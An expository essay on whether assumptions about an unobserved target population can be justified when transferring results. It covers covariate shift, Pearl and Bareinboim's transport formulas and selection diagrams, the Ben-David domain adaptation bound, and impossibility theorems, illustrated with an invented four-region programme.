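# Whether assumptions about an unobserved target domain can be justified

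## Source domains, target domains and the premise that joins them

In statistics and the philosophy of science, transfer means using results observed in some populations to draw a conclusion about another population whose outcomes nobody has observed. Economists and philosophers tend to call it extrapolation, while machine-learning researchers use several names, including domain adaptation. A ministry relies on transfer when it adopts a programme because of trials abroad, as does a hospital when it buys a diagnostic system built using data from another hospital's patients. Transfer needs a premise about how the new setting resembles the old ones, and the available data cannot confirm that premise. Whether anything else can justify it is partly a question of statistical method and partly one of epistemology.

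A domain is a population or setting with its own distribution of inputs and outcomes. Inputs are features that an analyst can record in advance, such as a patient's age, and the outcome is what she wants to predict, such as heart disease. Analysts have observed both in the source domain. The target domain is the one the conclusion is about, and its outcomes are missing. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, use a real pair of hospitals as their running example. The task is to predict heart disease from age and cholesterol, with patients in Budapest as the source and patients in Long Beach, California, as the target. The Long Beach patients are older on average, and a simple rule fitted to the Budapest data fits them poorly.

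Social scientists discuss the same step as a question of external validity. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, use "generalizability" for inferences from a sample to the population it came from and "transportability" for inferences to a different population, which they consider generally harder. They coded more than 1,000 randomly sampled articles from twelve social science journals and found that about 65 per cent mentioned external validity, but very few gave it a dedicated discussion. The premise needed to apply a result to a different population presumably often goes unstated.

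### A programme in four regions

Suppose that a programme has run in regions A, B and C, with a comparison group in each. It raised a test score by 2 points among younger people and by 10 points among older people. The authorities of region D want to know whether to adopt it. Nobody has tried it there, but a census gives the ages: 20 per cent of the people in D are younger and 80 per cent are older. An analyst weights the two effects by these shares:

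0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4

The programme is worth its cost if the average gain is above 5, so on this figure D should adopt it.

Now suppose older people in D would gain only 4 points. The average gain is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6, and the programme is not worth its cost. Every observed number would be the same, because the scores come from A, B and C and the census contains only ages.

The analyst's method is standard. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains it with class sizes. If smaller classes help more where teachers are better, an economist predicting the effect in a place with weaker teachers reweights the measured effect by teacher quality there. In his notation the effect on a person is *b* + *gW*, where *W* is a moderator (a variable on which the size of the effect depends), *g* is how strongly the effect depends on *W*, and *b* is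 the part that does not depend on *W*. Let *W* be 0 for younger people and 1 for older people. Then *b* is 2 and *g* is 8 in regions A to C, and the predicted average in D, where 80% of people are older, is 2 + 8 × 0.8 = 8.4. The census shows how *W* is distributed in D but provides no evidence about *g* there. If *g* is 2 in D, the average is 2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6.

Populations can differ in the distribution of a moderator, in a parameter such as *g*, or in the structure of the mechanism, as when a cause that works in one place has no connection to the outcome in another. Reweighting corrects only for differences in distribution. In Khosrowi's example, the parameter changes sign between populations. Supplementary teaching increases the benefit of schooling where it helps students review the material, but reduces that benefit where classmates stigmatize the students who need it. Reweighting by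 the amount of supplementary teaching would then adjust the estimate in the wrong direction.

### How much of the target an analyst can see

How much the analyst needs such a premise depends on what data she has from D. *When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) classifies machine learning methods by the data available from the target domain, and its terms apply easily to the example.

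| Data from the target | Usual name of the problem | In region D |
|---|---|---|
| None | Domain generalization | No scores and no census |
| Inputs only | Unsupervised domain adaptation | The census, but no scores |
| Inputs and a few outcomes | Semi-supervised domain adaptation | The census and a small pilot |
| Inputs and plentiful outcomes | Supervised learning | A full trial |

Without any data from D, the analyst could not compute the 8.4. She could say only that the average gain lies between 2 and 10, and even that assumes both age groups respond in D as they do elsewhere. More generally, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) state in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that without target data, researchers have to assume that some statistical regularity holds across both the sources and the target, and that algorithms differ in which regularity they assume. Researchers also make an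 assumption, less visibly, when they choose an algorithm's settings, because they need some standard of good performance, and any standard computed on the sources presupposes a relation between sources and target.

According to Ha and Chen, how much target inputs help depends on the direction of causation. If the inputs cause the outcome, a sample of target inputs shows how those inputs are distributed but adds nothing about outcomes given inputs. When the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, a change in the pattern of symptoms can provide information about how the disease now presents, provided the analyst has a model of the change. D's census is an example of the first case, since test scores do not cause age, so it supplies the weights 0.2 and 0.8 but no evidence about the 10.

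A pilot in D would change the problem, because even a few scores from older participants are evidence about the disputed number. The premise has to justify the step from source to target by itself only when there are no target outcomes at all, whether or not there are target inputs.

### Covariate shift and conditional shift

The premise behind the 8.4 is a version of the covariate shift assumption. On this assumption source and target differ only in the distribution of the observed inputs, while outcomes given those inputs behave alike. With *x* for inputs, *y* for outcomes, *S* for source and *T* for target:

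p_S(y | x) = p_T(y | x), while p_S(x) and p_T(x) may differ.

In the example, *x* is a person's age group and whether she takes part, and *y* is her score. The average gain would be 6 in a region with equal numbers of younger and older people and 8.4 in D, and the age mix would account for the whole difference.

The equation helps only where the inputs overlap. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) therefore adds the condition that every input in the target also occurs in the source. Together, the two conditions uniquely determine the target's outcomes given inputs. If D had many people over ninety and the trials had enrolled none, the trials would not determine how much those people would gain.

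Conditional shift is a difference between domains in how outcomes depend on the observed inputs. An example is region D with a gain of 4 for older people. Kouw and Loog use the term in this sense, as a synonym for "concept shift", but *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) uses it for a change in the distribution of inputs given outcomes.

Conditional shift can occur even if people in D respond to the programme just as similar people do elsewhere. Suppose that in every region the programme gives older people 12 points if they are in good health and 2 points if they are not. In regions A to C, four in five older people are in good health, so older people gain 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 points on average. In D only one in five is, so the average gain is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. An analyst who had recorded health in all four regions could reweight by it and predict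 the average gain in D correctly, but one who had recorded only age would face a conditional shift that she could not see. Whether a difference counts as covariate shift or conditional shift therefore depends on which variables the analyst has measured. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) accordingly states the covariate shift assumption as the claim that unobserved variables have the same distribution, given the observed ones, across populations.

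Statisticians who study treatment effects have their own version of the premise. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, call it conditional exchangeability for study selection. Among people with the same covariates, the outcome a person would have under each treatment must be independent of whether that person is in the study. This requires measurements of every variable that changes the effect and differs between study and target. An average effect requires only the weaker condition that the mean effect given the covariates is the same in the study and the target. For example, if everyone in D scored 5 points lower than their counterparts in A, both with and without the programme, the covariate shift assumption would be false for scores, but the prediction of 8.4 would still be right.

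Degtiar and Rose add two restrictions that matter in practice. First, the covariates cannot include whatever separates the study from the target, so "lives in D" cannot be used because nobody in the trials lives there. Second, the treatment and the measurement of outcomes must be the same in both places. Most methods correct for differences between people but assume that staff training, dosage and the timing of the test do not vary. The 8.4 figure depends on all of these assumptions, as well as the one about older people.

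A target-side assumption is a premise about which features or mechanisms the target shares with one or more sources. Covariate shift is one example. Another is label shift, where the frequency of outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs given each outcome does not. For example, a disease may be more common in one city than in another while its symptoms are the same in both. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) relaxes this premise by letting the symptoms change too, as long as their relative frequencies change by the same factor for every disease. It also repeats the older finding that transfer is impossible without some assumption. Researchers can also write such premises as a selection diagram, a causal graph that marks the mechanisms that may differ between domains.

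### What "untestable" means

The assumption that older people in D would gain 10 points is untestable in the sense that the analyst can neither confirm nor refute it from the data she has. Whether a premise is testable depends on the available data, so an untestable premise can become testable when more data arrive. If D runs its own trial next year and older people gain 4 points, that trial will be strong evidence against the assumption. Kouw and Loog explain that without target outcomes nobody can verify an assumption about outcomes given inputs, and that research on conditional shift needs outcomes from both domains. *Beyond Reweighting* concerns populations for which researchers had outcomes from both domains, so they could check a premise that the analyst of D cannot.

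Parts of the inference can be tested now. The census shows whether the trials include the age groups found in D, and the trials show whether A, B and C agree. The step from there to older people in D cannot yet be tested, and if the decision concerns the future, it cannot be tested until after the decision is made. As Findley and colleagues observe, researchers can never verify an inference about the future at the time of a study.

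A premise is unfalsifiable in principle only if no possible observation could count against it. A claim about the programme's effect on one resident comes closer to this, because she cannot both take part and stay out at the same time. Khosrowi (2021) notes in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* that researchers typically regard individual causal effects as unobservable. But a randomized trial in D would estimate the average gain among older people there.

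Untestable premises need not be arbitrary. *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from the research network Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP), says that extrapolation based on similar covariates is often reasonable if theory gives no sign of confounding. The way the data arose sometimes gives a stronger reason. Kouw and Loog point to sample selection, where source and target come from one underlying population and only the sampling differs. If the trial participants had been a sample of D's own residents, with the young over-represented by design and chance alone deciding who took part within each age group, the premise would follow from the sampling plan, even if the analyst had seen no scores from the rest of D.

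### Valid and sound extrapolation

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if, in addition, all the premises are true. Written out, the prediction for D is this argument:

1. In A, B and C the programme raises scores by 2 points among younger people and 10 among older people.
2. D is 20 per cent younger and 80 per cent older.
3. In D each age group would gain, on average, what it gains in A, B and C.
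4. Therefore the programme would raise the average score in D by 8.4 points.

The argument is valid. The trials support the first premise and the census supports the second. If older people in D would gain 4 points, the argument is still valid, but its third premise is false and its conclusion is wrong by 4.8 points. A correct conclusion would not show that the third premise is true. If younger people in D would gain 6 points and older people 9, the average would be 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.4, and the conclusion would be correct only because the errors for the two groups cancel.

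This argument fits a general scheme that Khosrowi offers. An extrapolation starts from evidence about an effect in a study population, here the trial results, and ends in a conclusion about a target population. It relies on assumptions about how the two populations are related, here the third premise and the tacit premises about staff and tests. These assumptions need support from background knowledge, such as a theory of why the programme works, and from supplementary evidence collected for the purpose, such as a survey of older people's health in D.

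How strong the assumptions must be depends on the conclusion. Someone who asks only whether the programme would do any good in D can tolerate a large difference between the regions, since a gain of 4 points instead of 10 would still be a benefit. The authorities ask whether the average gain exceeds 5 points, so that difference would change their answer. Khosrowi concludes that ambitious conclusions about the size of an effect need stronger assumptions, which are harder to support.

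He complains that the formal literature supplies valid templates but offers little on how to make their premises credible. He also considers a defence, along lines suggested by the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi, that a general method need only specify the conditions under which an inference is permitted and can leave the empirical work to others. That division of labour seems fair. The reweighting formula is not defective merely because it contains no information about older people in D. But the authorities of D need both the formula and the empirical work, and in their case the formula was the easy part.

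Justification also differs from soundness, since the analyst may have excellent grounds for a third premise that is false, or may guess correctly without any grounds. Khosrowi therefore treats adequate support for the conclusion and its accuracy as separate conditions of a successful extrapolation. The authorities can assess only the support when they decide, because accuracy becomes known only afterwards. He also requires that the conclusion answer the question asked and that the trial evidence still contribute to it. The last requirement responds to the extrapolator's circle, the worry that an analyst may have to know the effect in D before she can show that D is similar enough.

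## How transfer guarantees depend on assumptions about the target

The argument about region D relies on the undefended premise that each age group there would gain as much as it does elsewhere. Two formal theories of transfer state premises of this kind exactly and derive guarantees from them. One uses causal graphs to derive a formula for an effect in the target, and the other, from learning theory, gives an upper limit on a classifier's error rate there. Most steps in both derivations hold for any target, so we can identify where an assumption about the target is needed.

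Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) set out the causal theory in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* because they found that the existing literature listed many threats, meaning reasons why a result might fail to carry over, but very few conditions under which it would. They suspect this is because listing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites people to attack it, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

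### Structural models and interventions

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of background factors that the model leaves unexplained. For the programme in region A, with *z* for a person's age group, *x* for whether she takes part and *y* for her score, the equations are:

z = f_Z(u_Z)

x = f_X(z, u_X)

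y = f_Y(x, z, u_Y)

The *u* terms are the background factors, which have their own probability distribution. Each equation represents a mechanism, and leaving a variable out of an equation is a claim that the variable has no direct influence in that mechanism. A causal diagram shows the same structure as arrows, here from age to participation, from age to score and from participation to score.

The expression do(x) stands for an intervention, which the analyst represents by replacing the equation for *x* with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of scores if everyone took part, whereas P(y | x) is the distribution among people who chose to take part. The two differ if, for example, ambitious people enrol more often and would have scored well anyway. A randomized trial estimates P(y | do(x)), but only for the population in which researchers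 run it.

### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram is a causal diagram for two populations, a source and a target. Each population has its own structural model, and the two models share the same arrows. The analyst adds a node, usually labelled S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations, either in its equation or in the distribution of its background factors.

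Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, worded the condition as a discrepancy that exists, but the 2014 definition uses the word "might", so an analyst who is unsure about a variable should give it a node. If she leaves out the node at the outcome, she assumes that the outcome's mechanism is the same in both populations. If she puts a node at every variable, she does not assume that any mechanism is shared, and she can learn nothing about the target from the source. Removing any of these nodes adds an assumption about the target, in addition to the initial assumption that both populations have the same arrows.

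### From Los Angeles to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment at each age. Researchers want the overall effect in New York, where people are older on average. The example's diagram has arrows from age to both treatment and outcome, and from treatment to outcome. It also allows for hidden factors that affect both treatment and outcome. Its only selection node points at age. An asterisk marks quantities that belong to New York, and *z* now stands for age.

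1. P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))
2. P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z)
3. P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Line 1 splits the effect by age and is true in any city. Line 2 uses the fact that a treatment does not change anyone's age. Line 3 replaces the age-specific results for New York, which nobody has measured, with those from Los Angeles. This step requires the assumption about the target. The result is the transport formula. With two age groups and average gains instead of whole distributions, it is the calculation that gave 8.4 for region D.

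The diagram permits line 3 because it has no selection node at the outcome. The formal test is to delete the arrows into the treatment and check whether holding treatment and age fixed blocks every path from S to the outcome. The only such path runs through age, so holding age fixed blocks it. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables that passes this test S-admissible.

Suppose that nobody recorded age in either city, and that *z* is language proficiency, which correlates with age but has no effect on treatment or outcome. The same formula can then mislead, as some invented numbers show. In Los Angeles half the people are older. Younger people gain 2 points from the treatment and older people gain 10, so the average gain is 6. Thirty per cent of the younger people and 70 per cent of the older people are proficient, so the trial finds an average gain of 7.6 among proficient people and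 4.4 among the rest. In New York 60 per cent of people are proficient, and weighting by proficiency gives 0.6 × 7.6 + 0.4 × 4.4 = 6.32.

That figure is wrong under either of two natural explanations of the 60 per cent. New York may have the same age mix as Los Angeles, with people becoming proficient at a younger age. The selection node then points at proficiency, and the true gain is 6, the unadjusted Los Angeles average. Or proficiency may depend on age as it does in Los Angeles. Three quarters of New Yorkers are then older, the true gain is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 8, and the node points at age, which nobody measured. The records of proficiency are the same in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that the statistics of the observed variables do not determine whether a result can be transported, because that is a causal question.

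A further example concerns a biological marker that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the disease. If the cities differ only in how the marker responds to treatment, and nothing confounds treatment and marker, the correct weights are the marker's distribution among treated and untreated people in New York. The choice of formula thus depends on where the node points:

| Mechanism that may differ | Formula for the effect in the target | Data needed from the target |
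|---|---|---|
| Age distribution | Age-specific source effects, weighted by the target's ages | Ages |
| How proficiency depends on unmeasured age | The source effect, unadjusted | None |
| How a marker responds to treatment | Marker-specific source effects, weighted by the marker's distribution at each treatment level in the target | Treatment and marker |
| Who chooses the treatment | No further adjustment | None beyond what other nodes require |

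The last row holds because randomization in the source trial removes the influence of people's choices. If residents of D were keener to enrol than residents of A, that alone would not change the programme's predicted effect on them. The marker formula would be useless in D because nobody there has yet taken part in the programme.

### A selection node at the outcome

Suppose the analyst adds an S node to the Los Angeles diagram, with an arrow directly to the outcome. No variable lies between the two that she could hold fixed. Lines 1 and 2 are still true, but they contain the age-specific effects in New York, which she can no longer replace with those from Los Angeles.

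Once the diagram has a node at the outcome, it allows older people in region D to gain either 10 points or 4. Both gains are consistent with the trials and the census, so no formula that uses only those data can be right in both cases.

The target in Pearl and Bareinboim's theory is better observed than D. Researchers cannot run an experiment there, but they have records of treatments and outcomes under ordinary conditions. If nothing confounds treatment and outcome, comparing treated with untreated people in the target gives the effect, and the source trial is unnecessary.

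Even these records do not help when a hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome, as Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) prove in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*. In their construction, every variable is 0 or 1. The hidden factor equals 1 for half the people, and people who choose for themselves take the treatment exactly when it equals 1. In the source, the outcome is 1 exactly when the treatment and the hidden factor differ. Ordinary records from the source therefore contain no outcomes of 1, but in a trial that treated everyone, half would have an outcome of 1.

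Two models of the target fit everything researchers could observe. In the first, the outcome is 1 when the treatment and the hidden factor agree. In the second, the outcome is 1 for everyone. Under ordinary conditions the treatment and the hidden factor always agree, so under both models every outcome in the target records is 1. But if everyone in the target had to take the treatment, the outcome would be 1 for half the people under the first model and for all of them under the second. This diagram differs from one that permits transfer only in the node at the outcome.

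### What the completeness results prove

Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that determines, for any selection diagram and any causal effect, whether a transport formula exists. It either returns a formula, which they prove is correct, or stops at a part of the diagram that rules one out. They prove that whenever it stops, there are two models, like those just described, that match on all the data but differ in the effect. An earlier procedure of theirs could miss formulas that existed. They also show that the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x), is complete for this problem, meaning that these rules and ordinary probability are enough to derive every transport formula.

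These theorems take the diagram as given. An effect counts as transportable if the data determine it uniquely in every model that fits the diagram, whether or not the diagram is correct. Suppose the analyst of D leaves out a node that belongs at the outcome. The algorithm still returns the reweighting formula, which gives 8.4, but the programme raises scores by only 3.6. This does not contradict the soundness theorem, which assumes the diagram is correct. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method presupposes an analyst who knows, at least qualitatively, where the two populations may differ, and they regard such knowledge as a prerequisite for any attempt to justify transfer.

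A negative answer also depends on how little the diagram assumes. The diagram does not restrict the form of the equations, so any variable may change the size of the effect. Someone who also assumes, for instance, that effects are additive may be able to transport results that the diagram alone does not permit.

If no formula exists when the target has ordinary records of outcomes, none exists in D, where target outcomes are missing, because removing data cannot help. A formula that does exist may still contain target outcomes, as it does when it simply compares treated and untreated people in the target. The analyst of D therefore has to check that she can fill in every term.

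### One discrepancy set for each pair of domains

An analyst with several sources needs to state what the target shares with each of them. Pearl describes how to estimate an effect in pieces, taking each piece from a study that shares the relevant mechanism with the target. He contrasts this with the usual weighted average of studies, which he compares to averaging apples and oranges to learn about bananas.

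*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) expresses the assumptions as domain discrepancy sets. For two domains *i* and *j*, the set Δ_ij contains every variable whose mechanism might differ between them. Every pair of domains has its own set, including the pairs that contain the target. If regions A, B and C are the sources and D is the target, the analyst has to specify Δ_AB, Δ_AC and Δ_BC for the pairs of sources, and Δ_AD, Δ_BD and Δ_CD for the pairs that contain the target.

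The 8.4 is based on the premise that the score is absent from the three sets that involve D. Absence from one set would be enough if the analyst knew which one, because she could then use that region's trial alone. With ten sources, there would be 45 source pairs and ten pairs containing the target. The notation separates claims about these two kinds of pair. An empty Δ_AB is a claim about two regions that both have scores, and it does not by itself determine what belongs in Δ_AD.

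Covariate shift can be described structurally by including the inputs, but not the outcome, in the discrepancy set for source and target. If the background factors that affect the inputs are also independent of those that affect the outcome, this structural assumption implies the statistical one.

Jalaldoust and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when a variable belongs to the sets that involve the target. Ten binary causes and a hidden disturbance determine an outcome, and the disturbance flips the outcome one time in five. A variable W matches the disturbance 99 per cent of the time in one source and 98 per cent in the other, but only half the time in the target. A variable Z copies the outcome nine times in ten and otherwise copies W. The table gives the error rates of three classifiers.

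| Variables the classifier uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

An analyst who looked only at source errors would choose the first classifier, which is close to guessing in the target. The discrepancy sets would give her reason to distrust W. They would also show that the mechanism producing Z is the same in every domain, though many researchers would exclude Z because it is an effect of the outcome and they want a classifier that uses only causes. But she has to supply the sets herself. When they don't determine the target error, Jalaldoust and colleagues compute bounds on it.

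### The domain adaptation bound

Learning theorists usually start without a causal diagram. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask how many mistakes a classifier trained in one domain can make in another. Take the hospitals in Budapest and Long Beach. A hypothesis is a rule *h* that predicts, from age and cholesterol, whether a patient has heart disease. The analyst chooses her rule from some class H, such as all linear rules. Let ε_S(h) be the rule's error rate in the source and ε_T(h) its error rate in the target. The bound is

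ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The distance d(S, T) compares the patients and ignores their outcomes. Any two rules in H disagree about some patients, and they may do so more often in one hospital than in the other. The distance is twice the largest such gap over all pairs of rules in the class. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule in the class achieves on both domains:

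λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

Ben-David and colleagues call the rule that achieves this minimum the ideal joint hypothesis, h*. Writing ε_T(h, h*) for the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target, and likewise for the source, the proof runs as follows:

1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)
2. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d(S, T)
3. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h*) + ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T)

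If *h* is wrong about a patient in Long Beach, then either h* is wrong about her too or the two rules disagree about her, which gives line 1. Line 2 replaces the rate of disagreement in Long Beach with the rate in Budapest and adds half the distance, which by definition is at least as large as the difference between the two rates. Line 3 uses the fact that when two rules disagree about a Budapest patient, one of them is wrong. The first two terms on the right now sum to λ.

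This proof does not require heart disease to depend on age and cholesterol in the same way in both cities. If the relation were reversed in Long Beach, λ would be large and the inequality would still hold. The causal derivation needs an assumption about the target to reach its formula, whereas here the assumption enters only when someone substitutes a small number for λ.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule is wrong about 10 per cent of patients in Budapest and that half the distance is 0.08. If λ is 0.02, the rule is wrong about at most 20 per cent of patients in Long Beach. If λ is 0.6, the bound is 78 per cent, which is too high to be reassuring.

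### Which terms the analyst can estimate

The analyst can estimate the source error from source data alone. To estimate the distance, she can pool the patients from both hospitals, leave out their outcomes and train a classifier to guess which hospital each patient came from. The more often it guesses correctly, the greater the distance. The estimate is approximate, because finding the best classifier is computationally hard and a worse one understates the distance. When she works with samples, the bound also needs a correction, which shrinks as the number of patients grows.

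| Term | Data required | Can be estimated without target outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Source error, ε_S(h) | Source inputs and outcomes | Yes |
| Distance, d(S, T) | Inputs from both domains | Yes, approximately |
| λ | Inputs and outcomes from both domains | No |

The analyst can use source data alone to set a lower bound on λ, which is the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves in Budapest. If every rule does badly there, λ is large. But a rule that does well in Budapest does not show that λ is small, because λ also includes an error rate in Long Beach. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that estimating λ requires target outcomes, and that anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere.

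In their own experiments, they classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products, such as books and kitchen goods, as sources. They set λ aside on the grounds that one good classifier for all products probably exists, namely one that gives weight to positive and negative words whatever the product. This is the target-side assumption, and it is a plausible claim about English. More distant sources did lead to more errors on clothing. But the bound's numerical value was of little use, because for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss.

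### Small distances and large λ

Many adaptation methods try to reduce the distance between source and target, because it is measurable and λ is not. They transform the inputs so that the two domains look alike, and then look for a rule with a low source error. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show with a simple example that this can increase the target error.

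Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the outcome is 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the outcome is 1 below 1½. The rule "predict 1 between −½ and 1½" is correct everywhere, so λ is 0 for any class that contains it. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so the distance between them is zero. But the outcome is now 1 in the upper half of this range in the source and in the lower half in the target. Any rule that is right about an input in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so λ is 1, and a rule with no errors in the source is wrong about every case in the target.

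For a rule with no source errors, the bound is 1 both before and after the transformation. Before it, the inputs do not overlap at all, so half the distance is 1 and λ is 0. Afterwards, the distance is 0 and λ is 1. The analyst can measure the distance but not λ, so her measurements improve even though the bound does not.

A small λ is also a different assumption from covariate shift. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) alternate source and target inputs along a line, with every source outcome 0 and every target outcome 1. No input occurs in both domains, so the covariate shift equation holds trivially. If each domain has a hundred points and the class contains the rules that predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it, half the distance is 0.01, but λ is 0.99. The example depends on the lack of overlap, though they point out that little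 would change if every point had a very small probability in both domains. They also prove that covariate shift and a small distance together do not suffice for successful transfer, whatever the algorithm.

Conversely, λ can be small when the covariate shift assumption is false, provided the outcomes differ for few enough people that one rule still does well in both domains. λ also depends on the class of rules. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, before the transformation, λ is 0 if the class contains intervals and ½ if it contains only single thresholds, for the same two domains. Enlarging the class can lower λ, but it can also raise the distance, since a larger class contains more pairs of rules that might disagree at different rates in the two domains.

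Some theorists have removed λ from the bound. It appears because the proof uses h*, and *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) explains how to use the true labelling functions instead, which give the correct outcome for each input in each domain. A cross-domain error then replaces λ. This is the error rate of the source's labelling function in the target, or of the target's in the source, whichever is smaller. Zhao and colleagues likewise use the difference between the two labelling functions. These terms may be easier to interpret because they do not depend on a hypothetical best rule, but both contain the target's labelling function and so require target outcomes. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that many bounds contain a source error and a distance between inputs, and it repeats the warning that neither is much use when no rule does well in both domains.

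Adding more sources does not remove the problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues derive a bound for several sources that has a separate λ for each source paired with the target, weighted by how much the analyst relies on that source. These λs can all be small even if no single rule does well in every source. A second version of the bound uses the distance from the target to a weighted mixture of the sources, which can be much smaller than the distance to any one of them, but it requires a single rule that does well on both the mixture and the target. If doctors at two other hospitals joined those in Budapest, the first version would contain three λs, and each would include an error rate in Long Beach.

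## Why available data cannot confirm the assumption

The transport formula depends on a diagram that the analyst has to supply, and the learning bound contains λ, which she cannot estimate without target outcomes. Neither a better method nor a larger sample can remove the need for an assumption about the target. A general argument shows this by constructing two worlds that match in everything she could have observed but differ in their target outcomes. Any procedure that uses only the data must fail in at least one of them.

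### Two worlds with the same data

In the first world, older people in region D would gain 10 points from the programme, and in the second they would gain 4. The trials in A, B and C have the same results in both worlds, and so does D's census. The analyst therefore gets the same estimate in both, whatever formula she applies to those data. But the true average gain is 8.4 points in the first world and 3.6 in the second. These differ by 4.8 points, so her estimate is wrong by at least 2.4 points in at least one world. She also has to give the same advice in both, although D should adopt the programme in the first world and reject it in the second.

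Larger trials in A, B and C would not help, because each possible result has the same probability in both worlds. A randomized method would not help either, because its answers would have the same distribution in both.

The argument also applies to tests of the assumption. Suppose a test wrongly rejects the assumption 5 per cent of the time when older people in D would gain 10 points. The data have the same distribution when they would gain 4 points and the assumption is false, so the test still rejects it 5 per cent of the time, which is no better than rejecting it at random at that rate. Similarly, a Bayesian analyst who thought a gain of 10 three times as probable as a gain of 4 before seeing the data should think the same afterwards, because the data are equally probable in both cases.

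The data do exclude many other worlds, such as one in which the programme had no effect in A. The argument works only if both worlds are possible. If a sound theory of the programme rules out a gain of 4, the analyst can discard the second world, but her reason is the theory, not the trials or the census.

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) measures this indeterminacy as the uncertainty about target outcomes that remains after an analyst has seen the source data and target inputs and updated the probabilities of the possible true classifiers. It proves that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on the error of any learner. If two classifiers fit the data equally well but disagree about a patient, the uncertainty about her outcome is one bit when they are equally probable and about 0.47 bits when one is nine times as probable as the other. Because the data do not favor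 either classifier, their odds come entirely from the analyst's prior, so the measure shows how hard the problem is for someone with that prior.

### Reweighting that succeeds and fails on the same data

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues give two examples (7 and 8) that require opposite methods. In a version of their construction with specific numbers, every input lies between 0 and 1. Source inputs are spread evenly over that range, and the source outcome is 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The analyst must choose a threshold and predict 1 below it and 0 above it.

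If she minimizes her errors in the source, she sets the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies only the tenth of source cases above 0.9. A threshold of 1 would misclassify the fifth between 0.7 and 0.9. If she first reweights the source to resemble the target, only the cases above 0.9 count, and their outcomes are all 1, so she sets the threshold at 1. The first rule predicts 0 for every target case, and the second predicts 1.

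| | Example 7 | Example 8 |
|---|---|---|
| True target outcomes | All 1 | All 0 |
| Covariate shift assumption | True | False |
| Target error without reweighting | 100% | 0% |
| Target error with reweighting | 0% | 100% |

The labelled source data and the target inputs are the same in both examples, but the covariate shift assumption holds in one and fails in the other. The analyst therefore could not use these data to determine whether the assumption is true or whether to reweight. Reweighting is the standard correction under covariate shift, and Example 8 shows how much harm it can do when the assumption is false. An analyst who ignored the target inputs would have made no errors in that example.

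### The impossibility theorems

In Examples 7 and 8, the analyst does not know whether the covariate shift assumption is true. The two theorems in the same paper assume that it is, and each adds one further condition. Theorem 1 shows that covariate shift and a small λ do not suffice for successful transfer. Theorem 2, mentioned earlier, shows that covariate shift and a small distance between the input distributions do not suffice either. For any learning algorithm and samples of any size, some assignment of target outcomes meets the two conditions and still gives the learner a target error of at least one half, with probability at least one half.

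The proof of Theorem 2 uses the alternating points from the previous section, where every source outcome is 0. The target outcomes are all 1 under one labelling and all 0 under the other. Both labellings satisfy the covariate shift equation because the source and target domains share no inputs. Suppose a learner predicts 1 for 30 of the target inputs and 0 for the other 70. Its error is 0.7 under the first labelling and 0.3 under the second. Each prediction is wrong under exactly one labelling, so the two errors always sum to 1, and at least one is one half or more.

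Which labelling is worse for the learner may depend on the samples it receives. Ben-David and colleagues therefore divide the possible samples into those on which the learner does badly under the first labelling and those on which it does badly under the second. One of these groups has a probability of at least one half, so if the corresponding labelling is the true one, the learner does badly with at least that probability.

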